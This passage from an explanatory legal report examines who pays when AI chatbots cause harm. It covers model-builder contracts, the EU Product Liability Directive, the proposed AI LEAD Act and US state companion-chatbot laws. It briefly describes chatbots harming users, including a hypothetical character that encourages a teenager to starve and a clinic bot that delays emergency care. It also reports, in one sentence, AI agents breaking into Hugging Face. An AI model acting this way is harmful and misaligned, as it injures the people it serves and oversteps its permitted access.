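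The case is far from a final decision. Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On 22 June 2026 she declined to dismiss the central claims, according to CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring Discrimination* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the collective and reject wider classes that it says would include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also says the plaintiffs describe the same results at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not. If so, the plaintiffs will struggle to show that the software made a difference. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet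 found that Workday was in fact an employer's agent.

Chang's test for agency is who holds the power to decide. OpenAI was not an agent in *Walters* by that test, because the journalist wrote the question and judged the answer himself. A company that runs a finished service for a clinic that decides which patients see a doctor resembles Workday, while a model builder that only rents the clinic a general-purpose model is closer to the spreadsheet's maker.

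The agency theory also matters less to an injured patient than to Mobley, who needs it because the discrimination laws, unlike tort law, cover only certain kinds of defendant.

### What the model builders' contracts cover

Whether a customer sues one company or both, the contract between the companies affects who finally pays. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise to indemnify their business customers, but only against intellectual property claims, such as a publisher's complaint that a model copied its books, and not against claims for personal injury.

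The table compares the main terms. OpenAI's terms come from its services agreement of May 2025 and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a record of the version dated January 2026, lists the same liability cap and indemnity. Anthropic's terms come from its *Commercial Terms of Service*. For Google, the indemnity comes from Google Cloud's explanation. The customer's obligations and the restriction come from ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, and the cap comes from the Gemini API terms that ConductAtlas quotes.

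| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the model builder covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Those related to its own application or content, or to use that breaks the agreement | Those related to its or its users' inputs, or to use that breaks the usage policy | Those over its data or applications |
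| Cap on most other liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Restrictions and warnings | No minors without a parent's consent; not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and tell users to check facts | No AI agents in high-risk activities |

Copyright claims usually concern the training data, which the model builder chose and the customer never saw. The risk of injury depends much more on how the customer uses the model. This difference probably explains why the indemnities cover only intellectual property claims. A large hospital group might negotiate better terms, but a small clinic normally has to accept the standard ones.

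### A $5 million injury and a $200,000 cap

Suppose a patient tells a clinic's chatbot that she has a sudden, severe headache, and it advises her to rest. She is having a brain haemorrhage, and the delay causes injuries that warrant $5 million in damages. The clinic built the chatbot on a licensed model, and the contract caps the model builder's liability at the fees the clinic paid over the previous year, which were $200,000.

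The cap limits what the clinic can recover from the model builder but not what the patient can, because she never signed the contract. The clinic also could not easily protect itself by making her sign a waiver. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission.

We assume that she can collect the whole award from either company if both are liable, and that the clinic has agreed to indemnify the model builder, without a cap, for the clinic's own mistakes. The table gives each company's final cost after it has claimed what it can from the other.

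| Where the fault lies | If she collects from the clinic | If she collects from the model builder |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Clinic $4.8 million, model builder $0.2 million | Model builder $5 million |
| The clinic's system prompt | Clinic $5 million | Model builder not liable |
| Both (model 40%, prompt 60%) | Clinic $4.8 million, model builder $0.2 million | Model builder $2 million, clinic $3 million |

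In the first case, the model would have told anyone with those symptoms to rest, whatever instructions the clinic gave it. The patient may still prefer to sue the clinic, because the model builder can argue that a model is not a product and that the builder owed her no duty. If the court holds the clinic responsible for whatever its chatbot tells patients, much as Rivers held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, the clinic pays $5 million and recovers only $200,000.

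In the second, the clinic wanted to reduce unnecessary hospital visits and instructed the model never to recommend emergency care before a nurse had reviewed the conversation. Without that instruction, the model would have told her to call an ambulance. The clinic bears the whole loss, and if she also sues the model builder, the clinic may have to pay the builder's legal fees.

When both companies are at fault, tort law would assign $2 million of the damages to the model builder and $3 million to the clinic. If the patient collects the full $5 million from the model builder, it can recover the clinic's $3 million under the uncapped indemnity, so each company ends up paying its own share. If she collects from the clinic instead, the clinic can recover no more than $200,000 of the model builder's $2 million because of the cap. The second outcome is more likely because the clinic is easier to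 identify and sue.

The real contracts could raise or lower these figures. OpenAI's customers must cover claims "related to" their applications, with no stated exception for OpenAI's own fault. If a court read that clause literally, the clinic would have to reimburse OpenAI for the entire $5 million even if only the model was defective. But California courts usually require clear wording before they make one company pay for another's active negligence, so OpenAI might not recover that much. Anthropic's clause is narrower, though its lawyers could argue that a complaint about a chatbot's answer is always "related to" what the user typed.

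The liability caps also differ. Anthropic's expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's limits liability "under the Agreement", which gives the clinic more room to argue that the cap doesn't apply to a claim that OpenAI should pay part of a tort award. OpenAI's cap also does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Some contracts make an exception for injuries. Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* for European users of Kaggle, Google's data-science site, cap liability at $10,000 but exempt death or personal injury caused by negligence.

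### Changes made by the deployer

To divide the fault, experts would need to run the patient's messages through the same version of the model many times, with and without the clinic's system prompt, because the model's answers vary. If the model advised rest in 20 of 1,000 runs without the prompt and in 600 of 1,000 with it, the prompt would be the main cause. But OpenAI's agreement allows it to update its services periodically, so the version the patient used may no longer be available. A clinic that keeps full logs and asks its supplier to preserve that version has a much better chance of paying only part of the damages.

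Altering or misusing a product after its sale usually excuses the manufacturer only if the change or misuse was unforeseeable. A system prompt is rarely unforeseeable, since model builders invite their customers to write one. Further training by the deployer is a bigger change, and it can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the deployer only wanted to teach it medical vocabulary. The model builder can then argue that the defect was not there when it supplied the model, although this is harder if it sold the training service and knew of this effect.

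Restrictions on use help the model builder less than they seem to. OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment would support its claim that the clinic misused the model. But OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, so it could hardly say that medical use was unforeseeable. In the terms for that product, OpenAI tells customers to verify the product's information and exercise independent professional judgement about patients. This suits a doctor who reads the answer first, but offers little protection to a patient using a chatbot at home.

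### Open-weight models

A clinic can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the builder has published for anyone to run. The licences typically provide such models "as is", with no warranty and no acceptance of liability. The clinic pays no fees and gets no indemnity, so it normally has no contractual claim against the builder. If the patient collects $5 million from the clinic, the clinic normally can't recover even the $200,000 from the builder.

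The licence, like a paid contract, does not bind the patient, so she could still sue the publisher. Her case would be harder than one against a company that rents out its model. Strict product liability developed for businesses that sell things, and the publisher gave the model away. The publisher may also be in another country, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. The agency theory from *Mobley* would not help either. Chang argues that no agency relationship arises when an employer downloads and runs a published model, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

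The publisher also has less control than a company that runs its model on its own servers. It cannot see the clinic's conversations, cut off a dangerous application or repair copies already downloaded. This lack of control weakens a claim that the publisher should have intervened, but not a claim that it released a model it knew to be dangerous. The publisher leaves safety testing and monitoring to the clinic, but the clinic keeps the exact file the patient used, so its experts can repeat the conversation years later.

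Renting an open-weight model through a cloud company may not restore the missing protection. Google Cloud lists its own models, such as Gemini and Imagen, among the services covered by its additional indemnity. A clinic that runs another company's open-weight model on Google's servers might therefore lack even protection against copyright claims.

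## The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer is liable without fault for injuries caused by a defect. In California, by contrast, the families suing OpenAI still have to argue over whether ChatGPT is a product. The directive replaces one from 1985. It originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December, so products launched on the 9th are also covered.

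A directive requires the EU's 27 member states to pass matching national laws. Until a state does so, its residents may not benefit from the new rules.

### Which countries are ready

Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law by late summer 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws, and seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken only initial steps. The law firm found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

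Germany has since completed its new law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria is late. Its justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and Januschewsky found no government bill there on 4 December. Sweden planned to miss the deadline by about three weeks. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) reported that a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, with a vote due on 25 November.

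The European Commission can take states that miss a directive's deadline to court. It first sends a letter of formal notice and normally gives the government two months to reply, as it did for other overdue directives in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). This does little for someone injured in the meantime, because individuals generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. National judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as that law's wording allows. Since *Francovich v. Italy* (1991), a person who suffers a loss because a state failed to implement a directive may also be able to claim damages from that state.

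Whether the new directive applies depends on when the product reached the market, not when the injury happened. A chatbot already available in the EU stays under the old law, which left unclear whether software was a product, until someone substantially modifies it. Unless a safety rule sets a different threshold, an update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A company sued over an older app will probably argue that its latest model is a routine update, and the plaintiff will probably argue that it makes the app a new product.

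### Software counts, but information does not

Suppose a Berlin start-up launches a companion chatbot in January 2027. It rents the model from a model builder in California and writes the system prompt itself. A 15-year-old girl in Hamburg talks to one of its characters for hours a day. The character encourages her to eat less and less, and a psychiatrist eventually diagnoses her with anorexia.

The directive covers software however the supplier delivers it, so the start-up cannot avoid liability by calling the app a cloud service. The directive also applies if the app is free, provided the start-up supplies it in the course of business.

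Its best argument is that the girl's complaint is about information. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the directive's preamble that information is not a product and that product liability should not apply to the content of media files or e-books. This follows a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

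The girl can answer that no one wrote the character's replies in advance. The app generated them as it ran, and the preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Under the preamble, a manufacturer should also remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. Her argument is the stronger one, because the legislators named AI systems as products and a chatbot can do very little harm except through what it writes. But the preamble only guides interpretation, and no court has yet applied it to a chatbot. A reply that accurately repeated a diet from a website would also be closer to the newspaper column than one the model composed for her. She would be wise to complain as well about the missing age checks and the app's failure to respond to signs of an eating disorder, much as Megan Garcia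 did in Florida.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including the foreseeable behaviour of children, so terms of service that restrict the app to adults would not alone decide whether it is defective. Warnings also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The Georgia court in *Walters* gave disclaimers more weight, though that case concerned defamation.

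### The companies she can sue

The start-up is the obvious defendant because it is the app's manufacturer. It would still count as a manufacturer if it had bought the entire app from another company and put its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly concludes that a company selling AI agents under its own brand is likely to be held liable for them, even if another firm built them. The start-up is also liable for any defect in the rented model because it chose to build the model into its app.

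She can sue the model builder as the manufacturer of a component if the model was defective and made the app defective. She does not need to show that the builder helped design the app, which is one way to satisfy the American component-parts rule. The builder is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the start-up's instructions. So if the evidence does not show whether the model or the system prompt caused the defect, a builder relying on that defence loses.

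Because the model runs on the builder's servers, a court might call it a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product cannot perform one of its functions. The result would be the same, since the directive treats related services as components. A company that supplied only computing power might also fall under that definition, but it would be liable only if its service was defective, and a service that runs a dangerous model correctly is not defective. The directive does not list investors among the liable parties, so a claim like the one the Adams estate has made against Microsoft would have to rely on other law.

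A judgment against a company outside the EU may be hard to enforce, so the directive also allows claims against the EU importer of the product or component and any representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU for tasks under EU law. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign builders of general-purpose models to appoint such a representative, which could therefore be liable for a model it did not help design. If there is no importer or representative, claimants can turn to a company that handles warehousing, packing or dispatch, but this does not help those harmed by software. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same applies to an online marketplace, but only if it led consumers to think that it was the seller or controlled the seller.

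**Companies that change the model.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer. Suppose the start-up had downloaded a model and retrained it to be more affectionate, and the retraining had removed the model's safeguards. The start-up would be liable for the altered model, and the original builder could argue that the defect arose after release. That argument fails if the builder authorised the modification. A builder that sells retraining as a service has probably authorised it, but according to the preamble, merely making a change technically possible does not count as consent.

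**Open-source models.** The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the start-up used such a model, it would be liable for the model's defects, but the volunteers who made it would not. Whether the exemption covers models released by companies such as Meta or DeepSeek is much less clear. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company might also give a model away to attract customers for something else. Januschewsky, who develops software, doubts that a free tool on a business's website would qualify, since the commercial setting probably matters more than the price. The preamble describes open-source software as free for anyone to run and modify, but some model licences forbid certain uses.

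If both the start-up and the model builder are liable, the girl can collect her full damages from either. Suppose her damages are €500,000 and a court would assign 60% to the start-up and 40% to the builder. If the start-up pays her in full, it can seek €200,000 from the builder under national law and their contract. A clause capping the builder's liability at 12 months' fees might reduce that sum, but neither a contract nor national law can limit what either company owes her.

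Under a special rule for small software suppliers, the start-up could agree in advance not to claim anything back from the maker of the app's content filter if that maker was a small firm. The girl could still sue the maker for the full amount if the filter was defective. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting its partner and linked companies, so the leading model builders do not qualify. The directive leaves recourse between larger companies mostly to national law and does not specify whether they can agree to the same waiver.

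### Who must prove what

The claimant has the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive lightens that burden in several ways, including through presumptions that the defendant companies can rebut.

| Issue | What the girl must show | When a court presumes it | How a company can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | The app or model was less safe than the public could expect | The company withheld evidence, broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm, or sold a product that obviously malfunctioned | Evidence that its safeguards were adequate |
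| Causation | The defect caused her illness | The defect is proved and typically causes this kind of harm | Evidence of another cause |
| Either, in a complex case | The defect or the causal link is likely | Proving it fully would be excessively difficult | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood |
| Damage | A diagnosis and her losses | Never | Its own medical and financial evidence |

Her saved conversations and the psychiatrist's report should be enough to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. That could include the start-up's logs, its records of users' ages and the model builder's tests for replies about eating disorders. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document, and can require a company to present technical evidence in an understandable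 form. These powers apply only to defendants, which gives her a reason to sue the model builder as well as the start-up. If she sued only the start-up, she would need another legal basis to get the model builder's test results.

Reed Smith says the power to demand understandable evidence is a significant change for countries with little tradition of disclosure. The firm also warns that in many member states, companies cannot claim legal privilege over advice from their in-house lawyers.

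The rule for complex cases is the most useful one for a chatbot's user. The European Parliament and Council gave machine learning as an example of complex technology and wrote that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that proof would be excessively difficult. The girl still has to persuade the court that the defect or the causal link is likely. The directive does not define "likely", but the standard is plainly lower than the near-certainty German courts normally demand.

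An American plaintiff would gain less from this rule, because civil courts in the United States already require proof only that something is more likely than not. American rules on disclosure are also broader. Europe's main advantage for plaintiffs is having settled that software is a product. Its rules of evidence largely bring claimants closer to the position Adam Raine's parents already have under American law. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording on when proof is too difficult. Courts may have to decide whether the directive permits that, since it generally forbids states to be stricter or more lenient than its text.

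The companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. Germany keeps this defence for chatbots, but Finland excludes it. Even where it is available, the defence is unlikely to succeed, because a tester can discover that a model encourages starvation even if nobody can explain why it chose a particular sentence. The defect must also have remained undiscoverable while the product was under the manufacturer's control, so a company that can still update its model cannot rely only on what was known at launch.

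A court could reduce the girl's award for her own fault, though her age would make that harder to argue, but not for a stranger's wrongdoing. The directive protects anyone a defective product injures, including people who never used it. If a defect in a chatbot contributed to a shooting, its manufacturer, unlike a negligent company in California, would owe a victim full compensation even if the gunman bore most of the blame.

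### Which harm counts

The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes psychological harm if a doctor recognises and certifies it and it affects the person's general health. The girl's anorexia would qualify, as would the psychosis that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works blame on ChatGPT, but months of loneliness or distress without a diagnosis would not.

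She could recover the cost of treatment and any lost income. Compensation for her suffering or for her relatives depends on national law. If she had died, her parents could expect far less than an American award for losing a child. German courts use about €10,000 per relative as a guide for bereavement, excluding financial losses.

Defamation falls outside the directive because injury to reputation is not on its list of harms. Robby Starbuck would have to use defamation law in Europe too, as the campaign group Campact did against xAI in Hamburg. Jake Moffatt's claim over an air fare would also fail, because he lost only money. The preamble excludes discrimination as well, which rules out a case like Derek Mobley's. Companies cannot claim for any of their own losses.

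### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help with some of these excluded harms. It would have applied to claims that require fault, without creating any new liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. For example, if a rejected job applicant proved that an employer had ignored its duty to monitor a screening tool, the court could have presumed that this failure produced the tool's decision. The applicant would still have had to show that the decision caused a loss.

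In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of its drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, complained in 2022 that the proposal would still require consumers to prove fault in systems they could not see into. Technology trade associations argued that the new product liability rules and the AI Act made another law unnecessary. The law professor Philipp Hacker, in a 2024 study for the European Parliament, recommended a broader regulation on software liability, which would apply in every member state without national legislation.

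The argument resumed in the European Parliament in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", Stanciuc reported. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for an injured person, because the Act lets regulators fine companies but does not give victims a right to compensation. The Act can help victims indirectly, since breaking a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that a product was defective, but Parliament has just delayed a core part of it.

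The withdrawal makes little difference to the girl in Hamburg, because her claim does not depend on fault and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. It matters more to people like Mobley, who must rely on national law for both their claim and any help with evidence. It also affects people harmed by a business that uses an AI system without having made, branded or supplied it. A patient could sue the manufacturer of a hospital's diagnostic software under the new directive, but would normally need to prove fault to hold the hospital liable.

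Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist in the European Parliament, discussed these gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among AI companies in an interview with Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Some of his colleagues want to go well beyond the 2022 proposal. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, has called for a liability act that covers testing and development. The directive does not cover those stages, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face could not have used the directive even if the agents had been on sale, because it is a company. Stanciuc reported that Sam Altman has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

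## The AI LEAD Act, state laws and attorney general suits in the United States

EU law treats software as a product. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would do the same. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it on 29 September 2025, but it has not become law. Meanwhile, state legislatures have written their own rules for chatbots, and nine states have sued OpenAI. The White House has asked Congress to restrict what states can do.

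### What a claimant would have to prove

The bill treats every AI system as a "covered product". The definition includes any software that uses algorithms to make or assist predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it could cover a navigation app as well as ChatGPT. The main defendant is the "developer", which means anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. Model builders clearly qualify, and a start-up that builds a companion app on someone else's model probably does too.

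A developer would be liable if the claimant proved that one of these caused the harm:

- The developer designed the product carelessly.
- It carelessly failed to give adequate warnings or instructions.
- The product did not live up to a specific promise the developer had made about it.
- The product was defective and unreasonably dangerous in any use or misuse the developer could reasonably have foreseen, even if the developer had taken all possible care.

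A claimant who alleges careless design must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The AI LEAD Act does not require this for the strict liability claim. Plaintiffs would therefore rely on strict liability where they could, and developers would argue that a design can't be called defective without comparing it with a better one.

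The bill's definition of "design" includes the choice of training data, further training, testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product. A model builder therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that a dangerous reply was unplanned and so not part of the design. Developers would not have to warn about obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk is not obvious to a user under 18.

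The AI LEAD Act's list of harms is much longer than the EU directive's. It includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress, even without a medical diagnosis. Someone in Jake Moffatt's position could therefore sue over an air fare, and Robby Starbuck could sue over false accusations. Starbuck would still have to prove actual malice, because Congress cannot repeal a rule the Supreme Court derived from the First Amendment. The list also includes a "highly offensive" distortion of a person's behaviour, which could cover months of manipulation by a companion chatbot, but courts would have to work out what the phrase means.

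Durbin and Hawley included a finding that the bill sets rules for product liability "without implicating expressive speech". The finding would not stop a company from raising a First Amendment defence, since courts decide for themselves what the amendment protects. The bill does not mention Section 230, so a company could still use that defence too.

### When the deployer would pay

A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. A modification would be substantial only if it altered the product's purpose, function or design and the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it.

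This would matter to the clinic whose system prompt kept its chatbot from advising a patient to seek emergency care. The clinic could argue that it had modified nothing, because model builders expect such prompts. The patient has a good argument that the chatbot is itself an AI system and that the clinic designed it, which makes the clinic its developer even though another company developed the model. If courts accepted that argument, the lighter rules for deployers would mainly protect businesses that use a finished chatbot without changing it.

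Those businesses could have a case against them dismissed if the developer was also a defendant, was within the court's reach and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would owe whatever the developer would have owed. A shop that buys its chatbot from a financially weak start-up would therefore risk having to pay the start-up's liabilities. It could claim the money back, but an insolvent start-up could not pay.

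No such rule works in the other direction. In the earlier example, a jury awards $10 million and puts 70% of the fault on an insolvent start-up and 30% on the model builder. Under the bill, each would be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm" its own conduct caused. The drafters seem to have combined two opposite rules, and a court would have to decide whether the model builder owes $10 million or $3 million.

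Under the bill, a developer's contract with a deployer could not waive rights or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the product causes. A model builder that capped its liability to the clinic at $200,000 would have trouble enforcing the cap after a $5 million injury. The same ban covers terms of use, so OpenAI could not rely on a clause under which users accept all the risk. The ban would probably also defeat clauses that require users to resolve disputes in private arbitration instead of court.

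The US attorney general, state attorneys general, injured individuals and groups of individuals could sue in federal court. The bill does not list companies among those who could sue, even though its headings refer to harm "to business or consumer". Individuals would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not start until they turned 18.

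Under the AI LEAD Act, plaintiffs could sue only developers and deployers. The Adams estate would still need state law for its claim that Microsoft approved a dangerous release, as would anyone who accused a cloud supplier of knowingly helping a chatbot company. The bill would not block those claims, because it overrides state law only where the two conflict and lets states provide stronger protections.

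### Objections and prospects

The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened years earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises concerns about due process and fairness. The due process objection probably would not defeat the provision, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994) that Congress can usually create civil liability for past conduct if it says so clearly. The fairness objection is stronger, but it applies mainly to strict liability. Companies already owed reasonable care under state law when they released their chatbots, so they have little reason to object that a federal court might hold them to it.

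The bill's broad definitions are a more practical problem. Unlike the EU directive, the bill does not exempt non-commercial open-source software. A volunteer who publishes a small model for free would count as a developer and be strictly liable for its defects, with no revenue to pay for insurance.

PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as "Introduced" in late August 2026, eleven months after Durbin and Hawley filed it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and passage is very unlikely. Durbin is retiring from the Senate, so Hawley will need another Democratic partner to reintroduce it.

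Hawley is still pressing for liability, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would not help families like the Raines, whose children were not victims of hacking. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

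### California's AB 316 and SB 243

Two relevant California laws have been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Few companies had tried that argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of it succeeding and cited Air Canada's failed attempt in *Moffatt*. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that the ban might also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence would remain, and the final text expressly allows all three kinds of evidence.

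As a result, the law changes less than its subject suggests. It mainly prevents a company from assigning a share of the blame to software, which has no money to pay damages. OpenAI cannot tell a jury that ChatGPT acted on its own, but it can still use much the same facts to argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen a particular reply. A deployer can still blame the model builder, since evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity" remains admissible.

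The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) gives injured people a new claim. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI plainly qualifies. ChatGPT probably does too, because many people use it for company and the bill exempts business bots only if they have no other use, such as an airline's customer-service bot.

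The duties fall on the "operator", the company that makes the chatbot available to users in California. In the terms of this subject, that is the deployer. A model builder that only rents its model to a companion app has no duties under this law, and neither does an investor. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might think it was
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users in crisis to a hotline
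- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to software
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Suppose an operator knows that a girl is 14 and lets her talk to a character for six hours a day on 50 days, without giving her the two reminders due each day. If each missed reminder is a separate violation, she could claim for 100 of them, or $100,000. The statute does not define a violation, so the operator would argue that it broke the law only once. She would also have to show that the missing reminders injured her, so some of the difficulty of proving causation remains.

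The $1,000 minimum therefore matters most to people with real but modest injuries, who could not otherwise afford to sue. Actual damages for a death would be far larger, so a bereaved family might gain more from using the violation as evidence of negligence, which the law allows because its remedies add to existing ones.

Its main weakness is that the special duties to children apply only if the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, so a company can reduce its legal risk by not checking users' ages.

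### The laws of 2026

California went further on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. The law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill.

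The duty to alert parents could be very important in court. Under *Nally*, the case about a church's counsellors, California judges would probably have hesitated to create such a duty, but now a family can point to a statute. According to the California Senate sponsor's summary, families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections and harmful outputs. Operators must also undergo independent audits, whose findings go to the state's attorney general. In a version the California Legislature considered in mid-2026, public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

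Gluck and Fryc, in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By September, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

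They differ much more in who can enforce them. The table compares four of the main laws passed in 2026.

| Law | Notable requirement | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | Alert parents to a threat of self-harm | Public prosecutors; families, for some violations |
| Washington HB 2225 | Stop the chatbot from claiming to be human to any user | Attorney general; injured consumers |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Use clinical best practice when a user stays in crisis after a referral | Injured users, with a fixed minimum award |
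| New York's October law | Keep a dozen "unsafe" features away from minors | Attorney general |

The Oregon and Washington laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's is the tougher of the two because of its statutory damages, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains. Consumers can therefore sue, but only for injury to their business or property, which the state's Supreme Court held in *Ambach v. French* (2009) does not include personal injuries. Parents whose child died could perhaps recover a subscription fee this way, but would need ordinary tort law for everything else.

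Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October, and it also takes effect on 1 January. Companion chatbots may not tell a child that they are real people with emotions, use flattery or encourage secrecy. The attorney general can seek damages, closure of the chatbot and destruction of data, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Gluck told ABC News that some categories are so broad that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. The law also regulates what a chatbot may say, including opinions, so it is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than a rule about parental alerts.

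Connecticut, unusually, forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, as Tobey and colleagues describe. Having taken reasonable measures would be no defense if the company's tests had shown that the chatbot was still capable of those interactions. Almost any language model can be provoked into some harmful reply, so a literal reading would come close to banning companion chatbots for minors.

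The state laws differ in which chatbots they cover. Five states, including Colorado and Connecticut, cover any bot that simulates human conversation, while most of the others cover only bots that have an ongoing relationship with the user. All of these states except Hawaii exempt bots for business purposes or other narrow uses. Technology companies have been trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). A plaintiff could still sue an exempt company for ordinary negligence, but would lose the easiest evidence of what the company should have done.

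### The White House framework

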